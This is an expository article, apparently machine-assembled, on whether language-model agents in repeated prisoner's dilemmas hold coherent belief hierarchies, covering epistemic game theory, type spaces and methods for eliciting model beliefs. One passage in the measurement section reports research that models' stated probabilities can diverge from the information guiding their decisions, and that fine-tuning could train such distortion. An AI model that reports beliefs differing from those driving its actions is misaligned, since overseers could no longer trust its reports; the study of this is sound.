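# Belief hierarchies and coherence of language-model agents in repeated multi-agent games

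## Repeated dilemmas, beliefs and language-model players

A player in a game usually has to move before it knows what the others will do, so it acts on what it expects of them. It may also have beliefs about what they expect of it, and about what they think it expects of them. A belief hierarchy consists of a player's beliefs about what the others will do, its beliefs about their beliefs, and so on. Economists and philosophers developed this theory for human players and for idealised rational ones. Researchers now also use language models as players, which read the rules and the history of play and then choose a move. It is an open empirical question whether these agents have anything that works like a belief hierarchy, and whether its parts are consistent with one another. Repeated dilemmas are well suited to studying this, because the best move in them depends heavily on what a player expects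 of the other side.

### The prisoner's dilemma and its repetition

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time, without talking, whether to cooperate or defect. The usual payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Each cell below gives the row player's points first.

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does. It earns 5 points instead of 3 if the partner cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the partner defects. Two players who both reason this way get 1 point each when they could have had 3. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices in which each is a best response to the other. In a single round, a player who cares only about its own points therefore does best to defect, whatever it believes the partner will do. Beliefs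 matter even in a single round if the players care about each other. *Social Preferences and Cooperation* (2026), a theoretical paper on the single-round game, argues that altruism alone does not sustain cooperation there, and that cooperation depends on how altruistic each player believes the other to be.

In a repeated dilemma, even a selfish player's best move can depend on its beliefs about its partner, because the partner can respond to earlier moves. If both players know which round is the last, that round is the same as a single game, and both should defect in it. Cooperating in the round before can't change that, so both should defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round (backward induction). Many experimenters therefore leave the end open with a continuation probability, such as a 70 per cent chance of another round after each one. Such a game lasts 3.3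 rounds on average, and one with an 80 per cent chance lasts five. A player who gains two points by defecting now may then lose more than two later if the partner retaliates, so the decision depends on the player's belief about whether the partner would.

A strategy in the repeated game specifies a move for every possible history. Four strategies recur throughout the literature. Two of them, always cooperate and always defect, make the same move whatever the history. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then repeats the partner's previous move. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects, and then defects for the rest of the game.

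Three of these four strategies, always cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim trigger, make the same moves against a player that has cooperated so far. They differ only in how they would respond to a defection. That difference matters a great deal to an opponent, because defecting every round is the best reply to always cooperate but does badly against grim trigger when the game is likely to continue.

### How a language model plays

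*Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses a program to run the games. The program first turns the payoff table into sentences ("If you choose Option J and the other player chooses Option F, then..."). It then adds a history, with one line per round giving both players' moves and scores, and ends the prompt with a question about which option the model chooses. The program takes the model's answer as its move, does the same with the other player, works out the points, adds a line to both histories and sends the next prompt. The prompts use neutral letters instead of "cooperate" and "defect" so that those words do not bias the model's choice.

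Many models can also write out their reasoning before the final answer, in what is called a reasoning trace. Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) ask for one in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. Their prompt gives the payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) and a 70 per cent chance of another round, but does not name the game or the opponent's strategy. They tell the model to think step by step about what its opponent is likely to do, then give its move on the last line in a fixed format. Other experimenters forbid any explanation and ask only for the move.

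In a given game, such an agent's only information about its partner is in the prompt, and prompts differ between studies. Tirapongprasert and colleagues show the ten most recent rounds, while Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, shows the complete history and states the number of rounds in advance. With a short window, a grim-trigger partner that switched to permanent defection before the window began can look the same as one that defected from the start, and an agent that confuses the two has made no error of reasoning. A judgement about an agent's beliefs therefore has to start from the history it saw.

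The same holds for beliefs about the length of the game. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) corrects an earlier version that described a hidden number of rounds with a known upper limit of 15. If that limit is common knowledge, backward induction predicts defection throughout, and the sustained cooperation in the data would count as a departure from equilibrium. But the prompts had never told the models the limit. If a player thinks the game will probably go on, cooperating on condition that the partner does so can be equilibrium play, so the same moves need not be a departure from equilibrium.

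### Why a record of moves leaves beliefs open

Suppose two agents each play ten rounds with a partner that cooperates in every round. The first would rather earn 5 points by defecting than 3 by cooperating, but it cooperates because it expects its partner to respond to any defection by defecting in every later round. The second makes no forecast. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's last move. Both agents cooperate in all ten rounds, so no statistic computed from their records can distinguish the agents.

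Suppose both agents now learn that the partner never punishes. They could learn this from the rules, or from a program fault that turns an agent's cooperation into a defection a few times, with the partner cooperating after each one. The first agent no longer has a reason to cooperate, so it defects from then on and earns 5 points a round. The second keeps copying its partner's cooperation and still earns 3. The difference between them all along was the first agent's belief about what would follow defection, a move it had never made. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) uses the phrase "incidental path matching" for play that agrees with a cooperative equilibrium without the reasoning that would support it.

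Tirapongprasert and colleagues recorded a repeated game in which DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open-weight reasoning model of moderate size, played a partner that always cooperated. The model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected in all 23 that remained. The history in its prompt could not have shown that the partner would not punish defection, because the model had not defected before the switch, and a partner playing tit-for-tat or grim trigger would have produced the same history. The model may have become sure of its partner on thin evidence, taken a gamble, or begun to treat each round as a one-shot game, and its moves are consistent with all three.

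A model can also play well without a correct belief about its partner. When the partner moved at random, the same model put a probability of 0.87 on the best action, but it picked the partner's type correctly from a list only 26 per cent of the time when asked after its reasoning. Defection is the best reply to random play and also what the model tends to do when unsure, so an observer who saw only the moves would have overestimated how often the model recognised its partner's type.

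Models with matching records can also differ in the final round of a game of known length, when punishment is no longer possible. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 played 20 rounds against scripted partners. With generous partners, the three models cooperated in 91 per cent of rounds on average. In the last round with these partners, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation. Affonso found a similar split in ten-round games. Gemini 3 Pro's cooperation rate stayed above 54 per cent through round nine and dropped to zero in round ten, when Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57 per cent of the time.

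Last-round defection is equally consistent with an agent that had cooperated for fear of punishment and one that has learned from its training text that people defect at the end. Affonso suggests that the models that keep cooperating may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may simply not apply backward induction, which his design cannot rule out. The results also apply only to the versions tested. In the same data, the cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano.

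Averages over many agents hide even more about individual behaviour. In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) placed language models in a network of several hundred players and compared them with people who had played the same game. Cooperation among Llama 4 agents followed the human curve fairly well, declining early and then levelling off. But the individual agents varied much less than the people did, and they responded differently from people to what their neighbours had just done.

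### What CoopEval reveals and leaves undetermined

The benchmark *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) studies the actions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 and Gemini 3 Flash, the last both with and without reasoning. Its prisoner's dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, which rank the outcomes in the standard order. Each model was prompted to maximise its own points and gave a probability for each action, and a program then drew the move from those probabilities. In the repeated version, the models saw the last three rounds and were told that another would follow with a probability of 80 per cent.

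In the single-round dilemmas, every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. GPT-4o, the oldest model, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. Repetition sharply increased cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives a payoff of 1 and mutual cooperation 2, the average payoff rose from 1.10 in the single round to 1.77 in the repeated game. The average was only about 1.4 when the partner changed every round and the models could read each new partner's past moves.

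Unconditional kindness cannot explain the newer models' cooperation, because it would also have appeared in the single-round game. Something about meeting the same partner again makes the difference. An agent that fears punishment would produce this pattern, but so would one that copies its partner or one that has merely learned to associate repeated games with cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues also varied the continuation probability. Average payoffs were 1.86, 1.77 and 1.84 at 70, 80 and 90 per cent, with no trend. This does not distinguish the explanations, because all three probabilities are high enough for the threat of punishment to deter a selfish player in this game. An agent that weighs the future therefore has no more reason to change its play than one that copies. Telling them apart would take a new experiment with lower probabilities, at which the threat would no longer deter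 a selfish player.

The reasoning traces add limited evidence. A second language model, GPT-5.2, sorted the reasons in them into 15 categories. The most common were the pursuit of one's own payoff and attention to equilibrium, and in repeated play the traces often mentioned trust or influence over the partner's later moves. Reciprocity appeared occasionally, mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash. A label such as "trust evaluation" shows that a trace mentioned trust, but not how probable the model thought it was that its partner would cooperate, and Tewolde and colleagues did not ask the models for that probability. Gemini 3 Flash also earned the same average in the repeated prisoner's dilemma with and without reasoning, 1.77, and without reasoning there is no trace to sort. In their own study, de Melo and colleagues warn that a model's stated reasons may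 be after-the-fact rationalisations.

### Two orders of belief and four kinds of coherence

A first-order belief is about what somebody else will do, such as "I expect my neighbour to bring the ladder back." A second-order belief is about somebody else's first-order belief, such as "I think my neighbour expects me to lend it again." In a dilemma, an agent's first-order belief is the probability it assigns to its partner cooperating, and its second-order belief is about how likely the partner thinks the agent is to cooperate. The second-order belief can decide the agent's move, because an agent willing to cooperate may still defect if it thinks its partner expects it to defect and will defect first.

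Epistemic game theory studies what players believe about each other's choices and beliefs, and which choices are reasonable given those beliefs. Equilibrium analysis looks for sets of strategies in which each is a best response to the others, so in effect everyone's expectations are correct. Epistemic game theory treats that correctness as an assumption that needs justification. The need is especially clear in repeated dilemmas, which can have more than one equilibrium. As Tewolde and colleagues prove, mutual cooperation can be an equilibrium outcome when the game is likely enough to continue, but permanent defection by everyone remains an equilibrium too. The equilibrium concept alone does not determine which of these outcomes two players will reach.

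An agent's beliefs can be coherent in four separate senses. Hierarchical coherence means that the levels of belief agree, so the agent's joint belief about its partner's beliefs and moves implies the same chance of cooperation as its direct belief about those moves. Dynamic coherence requires the agent to revise its beliefs after each new observation according to Bayes' rule, the standard rule of probability for learning from evidence. Belief-action coherence requires the agent's move or strategy to be a best response to its own beliefs, whether or not they are true. Framing stability means that different ways of asking for the same belief get compatible answers.

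An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another. Akata and colleagues had GPT-4, now an old model, play a coordination game in which the two players score only if they choose the same option, though each prefers a different one. Its partner alternated between the two options. When asked to predict the partner's next move, GPT-4 answered correctly from the fifth round on, but in ordinary play it kept choosing its own preferred option and scored nothing every other round. Its moves alone would have suggested that it had not detected the alternation. When the prompt asked for a prediction before each move, GPT-4 began to alternate too, so asking about its belief changed the behaviour that the belief was meant to explain.

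## What a belief hierarchy is and when it is coherent

Agreement between the levels of belief needs a formal definition more than the other three kinds of coherence do. The informal idea of a second-order belief is too vague to test for agreement because it does not specify how the partner's expectations relate to its moves.

### Building the hierarchy

In one round of a repeated two-player dilemma, the partner can cooperate or defect, so an agent's first-order belief is one number, the probability that its partner cooperates. Its second-order belief is a distribution over pairs, each containing a move by the partner and a first-order belief the partner might hold about the agent, for example "my partner cooperates, and it expects me to cooperate with probability 0.8". The third-order belief adds the partner's second-order belief to each pair, and higher orders continue in the same way.

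Let Δ(X) be the set of all probability distributions over a set X, and let X₁ be the set of the partner's moves. Then X₂ = X₁ × Δ(X₁), X₃ = X₂ × Δ(X₂), and each later set is built the same way. One chain of sets is enough because both players have the same moves. The agent's belief of order k, pₖ, is a distribution over Xₖ, and the belief hierarchy is the sequence p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on. X₁ has two members, but X₂ is infinite because the partner's forecast can be any number from 0 to 1.

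X₁ could also contain the partner's strategies for the whole game, but a player has 32 strategies in a two-round game and more than two million in a three-round game. So in practice a tester has to ask about the next move or a short list of strategies, such as tit-for-tat and grim trigger.

Dekel and Siniscalchi (2015), in *Epistemic Game Theory*, use a small example to show why the second-order belief has to cover pairs, each made up of the other player's move and his belief. Two players each choose heads or tails, and both want to match. The first thinks the second is equally likely to play either. She also thinks it equally likely that he is sure she will play heads and that he is sure she will play tails. These two beliefs don't determine whether she believes he is rational. She may think he will play whatever he expects her to play, which is rational, or that he will always play the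 opposite, which is not. Only the joint distribution of his moves and beliefs distinguishes the two cases.

The hierarchy contains no beliefs about the agent's own move. The 0.8 above is the partner's forecast, and an agent that has already decided to defect can be certain it is too high. Dekel and Siniscalchi leave out beliefs about oneself because they want every belief in the hierarchy to be measurable, in principle, by an observer who offers bets. Bets don't reliably measure a player's beliefs about its own move, because the player can choose the move that wins the bet.

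### When the levels agree

A belief about pairs implies a belief about moves. Adding up the probabilities of all the pairs in which the partner cooperates gives the marginal probability of cooperation. The first two orders are coherent if this marginal equals the first-order probability of cooperation. The whole hierarchy is coherent if the marginal of pₖ on Xₖ₋₁ is pₖ₋₁ for every k from 2 upwards.

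Suppose an agent, asked directly, says that its partner will cooperate with probability 0.6. Asked about moves and forecasts together, it gives this answer:

| Partner's move | Partner's forecast of my cooperation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Cooperates | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Defects | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The partner cooperates in the first two rows, whose probabilities add up to 0.7. The direct answer was 0.6, and no single probability distribution gives both.

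If the agent bets at these odds, it is certain to lose 0.10. It would accept 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if the partner cooperates, and pay 0.50 for a ticket on the first row and 0.20 for a ticket on the second, which leaves it down 0.10. If the partner defects, no ticket pays. If the partner cooperates, with either forecast, the agent collects 1 and pays out 1.

The arithmetic does not show which answer is wrong. The agent could raise its direct answer to 0.7, or move 0.1 of probability from the cooperating rows to the defecting one. Either change makes the two answers coherent, but not necessarily accurate.

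Putting these questions to a language-model agent is a proposed test. The experiments described so far asked for a move, a forecast of the next move or a guess at the partner's type, and none of those answers contains a joint distribution. A tester would also have to rule out sensitivity to wording as a simpler explanation for any gap between the orders. If two wordings of the direct question produce 0.6 and 0.7, the agent lacks framing stability, and that alone may explain the gap.

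Agents with very different beliefs can give the same answer to the question "How likely does your partner think you are to cooperate?" The agent in the example would answer with the mean of the forecasts, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.5. In the table, a partner with the high forecast is certain to cooperate, and one with the low forecast cooperates with probability 0.4. Suppose a second agent puts probability 0.2 on (cooperates, 0.8), 0.3 on (defects, 0.8) and 0.5 on (cooperates, 0.2). The chance of cooperation is still 0.7 and the mean forecast is still 0.5, but now a partner with the high forecast is likely to defect, and one with the low forecast is certain to cooperate. The first agent thinks that its partner rewards expected cooperation, while the second thinks that its partner exploits it.

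Any mean forecast from 0 to 1 is also compatible with any first-order belief about the chance that the partner cooperates, because the agent may think that the partner's forecast and move are independent. An experiment that collects one number for each order therefore cannot detect hierarchical incoherence, even with carefully worded questions.

### Types as a short description of a hierarchy

John Harsanyi addressed the problem of endless beliefs about beliefs in a three-part paper of 1967–68 on games in which players do not know each other's payoffs. He proposed giving each player a list of possible types. A type fixes the player's payoffs and its beliefs about the other players' types, and each player knows its own type but not the others'. These beliefs about types generate the whole hierarchy, so nobody has to write it out.

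The example above fits this description. The agent is of type A1 or A2 and its partner of type B1 or B2. Payoffs are the same for all types, so the types differ only in their beliefs. The first table gives the agent's beliefs about the partner's type and move.

| | B1 cooperates | B1 defects | B2 cooperates | B2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| **A2** | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

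The second gives the partner's beliefs about the agent.

| | A1 cooperates | A1 defects | A2 cooperates | A2 defects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **B1** | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| **B2** | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 |

An agent of type A1 believes its partner will cooperate with probability 0.7, which is the sum of the two columns in which the partner cooperates. Its second-order belief depends on what each partner type expects. B1 expects cooperation with probability 0.8 and B2 with probability 0.2. Replacing the names B1 and B2 with these forecasts turns A1's row into the joint belief of the earlier example.

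The agent's third-order belief is about its partner's estimate of the agent's own forecast. B1 assigns probability 0.8 to an agent that cooperates and expects cooperation at 0.7 (type A1), and 0.2 to an agent that defects and expects it at 0.1 (type A2), so its average estimate of the agent's forecast is 0.58. B2 reverses the weights, and its average is 0.22. A1 thinks the two partner types are equally likely, so its average estimate of its partner's estimate is 0.40. Since A1's actual forecast is 0.7, it thinks its partner underestimates its trust.

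The same procedure gives the beliefs at the fourth order and every later one, so sixteen numbers describe four infinite hierarchies. The tables do not require the players' beliefs to come from a common prior. The hierarchies are automatically coherent because each type's beliefs at every order come from the same row. A researcher who fits types to an agent's behaviour has therefore assumed hierarchical coherence and cannot use the fitted model to test it.

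*Formulation of Bayesian Analysis for Games with Incomplete Information* (Mertens and Zamir, 1985) proved that types can represent every coherent hierarchy, which Harsanyi had not shown. Mertens and Zamir start from a set S of everything the players may be uncertain about, and construct a "universal" space in which a type is a joint probability distribution over S and the other players' types. To avoid a circular definition of types, they build the space one order at a time and prove that every coherent hierarchy of finite height extends to the next order.

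Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel reached the result in a different way in 1993. Dekel and Siniscalchi explain that a coherent hierarchy is equivalent to a single probability distribution over the partner's moves and entire hierarchies. But a coherent agent may think that its partner is incoherent, and an incoherent partner corresponds to no type. Types and hierarchies match one to one only if each player is also certain that the other is coherent, certain that the other is certain of this, and so on. This is a strong assumption when the partner is a language model, because the agent may have good reason to doubt its partner's coherence.

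### Belief, knowledge and what the uncertainty is about

An agent can be certain of something and still be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) reserves "knowledge" for information that is true and that nothing learned later could overturn. A player knows an event if the event holds in every situation compatible with the player's information. The player believes the event, in the usual sense of this literature, if it assigns the event probability 1. Suppose an agent and its partner have both cooperated for ten rounds. The agent knows the partner's ten moves if its prompt reports them correctly. It may believe with probability 1 that the partner plays grim trigger, but it does not know this, because a partner that always cooperates would have produced the same history.

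A tester also has to specify what the beliefs are about before comparing them. An agent that gives its partner a 0.3 chance of defecting may be unsure only which move the partner will make. It may instead suspect the partner gets something from the game besides points, which is uncertainty about payoffs. Or it may think the partner believes this is the last round, so that the two are in effect playing different games. Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs.

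An agent can predict its partner's move from beliefs about the partner's payoffs only if it also assumes something about how the partner chooses. Work in Harsanyi's tradition usually assumes that every player chooses optimally given its beliefs, but epistemic game theory allows a player to believe that its opponent is irrational. So if an agent's forecast of its partner's move seems inconsistent with its beliefs about the partner's payoffs, the agent may be coherent but doubt that its partner is rational.

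### Whether a finite agent can have an infinite hierarchy

No person or computer works through infinitely many levels of belief, and even a few levels are hard. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026) tested four frontier models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about who believes what in a story. Under direct prompting, average accuracy fell from 73.5 per cent at the first order to 20.0 per cent at the fourth, and GPT-6 Sol's accuracy fell from 92.0 to 32.5 per cent. People also did badly in a small pilot where they could not reread the stories, answering 6.7 per cent of the fourth-order questions correctly, compared with 41.7 per cent of control questions on which lower-order reasoning can help. Because the questions are about characters in stories, they measure the ability to follow nested beliefs, not what a model believes about its own partner in a game.

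The philosopher David Lewis offered an answer to the objection in 1969. Two people who look each other in the eye each believe that they have eye contact, that the other believes it, and so on without end. *Bounded Reasoning and Higher-Order Uncertainty* (Kets, 2012) cites Lewis's remark that such a series is "a chain of implications" and does not describe steps in anyone's reasoning. Finite type spaces make this answer precise. The two tables above imply a belief at every order, and an agent could hold their sixteen numbers without ever working out the tenth-order belief. Using finite tables loses little, because Mertens and Zamir also proved that finite spaces can approximate the infinite ones as closely as one likes.

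This reply shows that an infinite hierarchy can have a finite description, but not that any particular agent has an infinite hierarchy. Kets allows for agents without one, using types that have a coarse view of the other player. In one of her examples, a type of Ann's does not distinguish between two of Bob's types, which hold the same belief about the facts but different beliefs about what Ann believes. Ann therefore has first-order and second-order beliefs but no definite third-order belief. A language model in that position would probably still give a number if asked for its third-order belief, and the number would look like evidence of a belief the model doesn't have.

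In practice, tests have to stop at some finite order, and most will stop at two. If the first two orders don't match, the entire hierarchy is incoherent. If they do match, then by Mertens and Zamir's extension result some fully coherent hierarchy fits the agent's two answers, but the agent's actual third-order belief may still contradict its second. Two orders are enough to tell whether the agent thinks its partner is rational, provided that the payoffs are known and the moves in the question are whole strategies. They are not enough to tell whether the agent thinks its partner considers the agent rational, because that depends on the agent's third-order belief.

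How much this limit matters depends on what the beliefs are about. If p₁ covers the partner's complete strategy, the agent's best response depends on p₁ alone, and the higher orders matter only for how the agent arrived at p₁ and would revise it. If the hierarchy is about payoffs or other facts of the game, the agent still has to work out what its partner will do. Kets points out that in such games the best action given the first k orders can change when order k + 1 is added, however large k is.

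### What it means to ascribe a hierarchy to a language model

Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a language model to have even a first-order belief. On one view, stated by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman in a 2025 paper, a system has certain beliefs and desires if we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it is rational and has them. On the other view, a belief must be an internal state that represents something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein consider internal representations separately from dispositions to act, and argue that language models meet key conditions of several theories of representation.

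The predictive view has the advantage of being testable against behaviour. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) apply it to one-off yes-or-no questions and find that a single inferred number predicts most answers of capable models such as GPT-5.6 Terra. They concede that a sceptic could accept every prediction and still deny that the models believe anything. The result also supports first-order beliefs at most, because a single number about a yes-or-no question contains much less information than a joint distribution over moves and forecasts.

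Under a strict predictive view, a system has only those beliefs that make its actions rational. It can then hardly fail to act on its beliefs, so much of what looks like belief-action incoherence disappears by definition. Smolin and Wilder avoid this by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that each answer reflects with some noise. The answers 0.6 and 0.7 could then be two imprecise readings of one belief. Someone who looks for internal states might instead suspect a separate state behind each answer. Repeated trials would help to decide, since averaging over many of them should remove random noise but not a conflict between two states.

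Second-order beliefs are harder to ascribe on the predictive view, because two agents with the same p₁ and different p₂ can have the same best response in the game they are playing. When they do, their moves can't show which second-order belief to ascribe, so the evidence has to come from answers to questions, other games, or the model's internals. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) records the activations of Qwen3 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and gpt-oss 20B as they choose a move after a simulated history, and searches them for the opponent's strategy, which is a first-order quantity. Even if a researcher can read the strategy from the activations, the model may not use that information.

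*Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) constructs a universal type space for AI agents, modelled on Mertens and Zamir's. The paper notes that "preferences" may only be shorthand for coherent behaviour when applied to an AI system. It calls the type space a benchmark and adds that present systems may lack sophisticated higher-order beliefs. The type space lets theorists describe any belief hierarchy an agent might have, but it provides no evidence that an existing model has one.

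On either view, a tester has to decide whose beliefs to measure. Smolin and Wilder distinguish a model, which is a set of weights, from an instance, which is the model together with the text in its context window. Beliefs about a particular partner belong to the instance, because the history of play is in that text. Two instances that reason separately about the same history may form different beliefs. If one answers the direct question and the other answers the joint question, their answers can conflict even though each instance is coherent. A fair test would have the model reason once and then ask each question in a separate copy of the resulting text, so that neither answer can influence the other.

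## How a language model's beliefs are measured

Testers have to obtain an agent's beliefs, which is called elicitation, before they can compare those beliefs with each other or with the agent's moves. Researchers mostly use four methods: they ask the model for a probability, offer it bets, look at the probabilities it computes for possible answers, or train a small model to read its activations. Each method assumes something about how beliefs show up, and gives a wrong number when that assumption fails. In the examples below, the agent assigns probability 0.7 to its partner cooperating in the next round.

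### Four methods and their assumptions

The simplest method is to ask the model for a probability. Smolin and Wilder have it reason first and then write a number between 0 and 1 in a fixed format. The tester assumes that this number comes from the same belief that guides the model's moves. But the number is only another piece of text, and Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, warn that fine-tuning could train a model to state distorted probabilities while basing its decisions on something else. They gave GPT-5, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout descriptions of patients, and asked for the probability of a medical condition in one conversation and for a diagnosis in another. Adding the diagnosis to the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting whether the patient had the condition, on average by 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout and by 5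 per cent for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort. These two models' stated probabilities therefore left out some of their information about the condition.

Researchers can also measure a belief by asking the agent to accept or decline bets instead of stating a probability. Suppose the agent wins g points if its partner cooperates and loses l points if the partner defects. If the agent believes the partner will cooperate with probability p, it expects to gain pg − (1 − p)l, which is positive when p is greater than l/(g + l). The threshold is 0.6 for a bet with a gain of 2 and a loss of 3, and 0.8 for a bet with a gain of 1 and a loss of 4. An agent with a belief of 0.7 should therefore accept the first bet and decline the second. These two choices place its belief between 0.6 and 0.8, and further bets would narrow the range.

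The calculation assumes that the agent values every point equally. A cautious agent might decline both bets and so look less confident in its partner than it is. An agent that is also playing the game might use bets on its partner's move as insurance, which experimental economists call hedging. If it cooperates, it loses points when its partner defects, so it may accept a bet on defection at poor odds even if it doesn't think defection is likely.

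The third method uses the probabilities a language model computes as it produces text. Before writing each token (a word or part of a word), the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. A tester can ask the model whether its partner will cooperate or defect and compare the probabilities of the two answers, whichever one the model writes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu do this for an opponent's hidden card in a poker game, with the numbers 1 to 20 as the possible answers.

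Measuring a belief by the probability that a model writes an answer assumes that this probability equals the model's degree of belief in the answer. But "cooperate" is the best one-word answer for any agent whose belief that its partner will cooperate is above 0.5, so a model could give that word a probability of 0.99 while its belief is 0.7. If the model has just written a reasoning trace that concludes "my partner will probably cooperate", the next word is almost settled, and its probability is a poor measure of how likely the model considered cooperation. The answer's label can also affect its probability. Sobotka and colleagues found that their models consistently favoured certain letters when choosing between actions A and B. A tester who codes the answers as letters should therefore also ask with the letters swapped and average the two results.

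A linear probe estimates a model's beliefs from its activations, so the model does not have to state them. The activations are the list of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes a prompt. If h is this list for one layer, the probe computes Wh + b, where W and b are fitted in advance so that the output predicts some known quantity. Sobotka and colleagues simulated 4,000 histories of their repeated games against opponents with randomly drawn strategies. They recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the model chose its move. They fitted the probe on 65 per cent of the games to predict the opponent's true probability of each action, used 15 per cent to choose settings, and tested it on the remaining 20 per cent. The probes were mostly more accurate than the models' own answers.

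Accuracy is a doubtful criterion for a measure of belief, because beliefs can be false. Suppose a model overestimates every partner's chance of cooperating by 0.2. Fitting the probe to the truth would largely cancel this error through the constant b, so the probe would show accurate beliefs that the model does not have. Yamin and colleagues raise a related objection, that the labels used in training add information from outside the model. Sobotka and colleagues accept this limitation and define an internal belief as the estimate that a linear readout can recover, whether or not the model uses it. Testing whether the model uses the estimate requires another experiment, such as shifting the activations in the probe's direction and checking whether the model's moves change.

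A probe may also do the inference itself instead of reading the result of the model's inference. To check, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of linear model directly on the information in the prompt. This baseline performed near chance on the opponent's type and the game's equilibrium, so the activations must contain something that the model had worked out. On the opponent's strategy, it performed nearly as well as the probe, because the strategy is roughly the frequency of past moves. In repeated dilemmas, a successful probe for the partner's rate of cooperation, an obvious target, may therefore show little more than that the activations still contain the history.

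### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

Experimenters who ask people for probabilities often pay them according to a scoring rule, which turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. The best-known example is the Brier, or quadratic, score, which Glenn Brier published in a 1950 paper on verifying weather forecasts. Let r be the reported probability that the partner cooperates, and let y be 1 if the partner cooperates and 0 if it defects. The loss is (r − y)².

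An agent with belief p expects a loss of (1 − r)² with probability p, and of r² with probability 1 − p. The total is

p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

Only the first term on the right depends on the report, and it is zero when r = p. Any other report increases the expected loss by the square of its distance from the belief. The second term is the loss that remains because the agent is unsure of the outcome. For an agent with belief 0.7, the expected losses are as follows, with the expected absolute difference between r and y for comparison.

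| Report | Expected Brier loss | Expected absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If an agent believes an event has a probability of 0.7, it minimizes its expected Brier score by reporting 0.7. Its expected loss is then 0.21, compared with 0.30 if it claims certainty that the event will happen. Under absolute loss, the agent does best to claim certainty. Absolute loss therefore rewards forecasters for exaggerating, even though scoring them by how close they are to the outcome seems natural. The Brier score gives only a weak incentive for honesty near the truth, since reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7 raises the expected loss by only 0.01.

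*Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (2026) includes the instructions that human players received in one experiment. Before a repeated game, each participant stated how many times out of 100 they expected the other player to choose each of ten plans. Participants started this task with 400 points and lost some for inaccuracy. The instructions said that truthful answers would earn the most on average, that participants could skip the payment details, and that no other participant would see their answers. A 2022 study by Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, cited in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), supports making the payment details optional. People in that study reported more accurate beliefs when experimenters told them that honesty paid best than when experimenters described the payments explicitly.

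### A score without a payment

The derivation shows which report minimises the expected loss, but it gives nobody a reason to minimise it. In experiments with people, a lower loss earns the participant more money. A language model whose prompt includes "squared error will be used to score your answer" receives no payment. The sentence may lead to a more careful answer, as any request for care might, or it may have no effect. Yamin and colleagues note that it is hard to give a model credible incentives in a simulation, and they avoid assuming that it has any particular goal.

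They also tested the effect of such a sentence in the four medical tasks. The ordinary version of the prompt asked for a probability, and a second version added that squared error would determine the score. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) difference between answers to the two versions and the spread (standard deviation) of repeated answers to the ordinary version.

| Model | Difference between versions | Spread of repeated answers |
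|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.22 | 0.10 |

Announcing the score made no difference distinguishable from noise for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1. These models may already have been giving their best estimates, or the announcement may not have influenced them, and the data can't show which. Llama 4 Scout's answers changed far more, by 0.22. Noise alone does not explain this change, because two independent answers with a spread of 0.10 would typically differ by about 0.14. The comparison shows that Llama 4 Scout's answers were sensitive to a sentence that should not alter a belief about a patient, but not that its new answers were more honest than the old ones.

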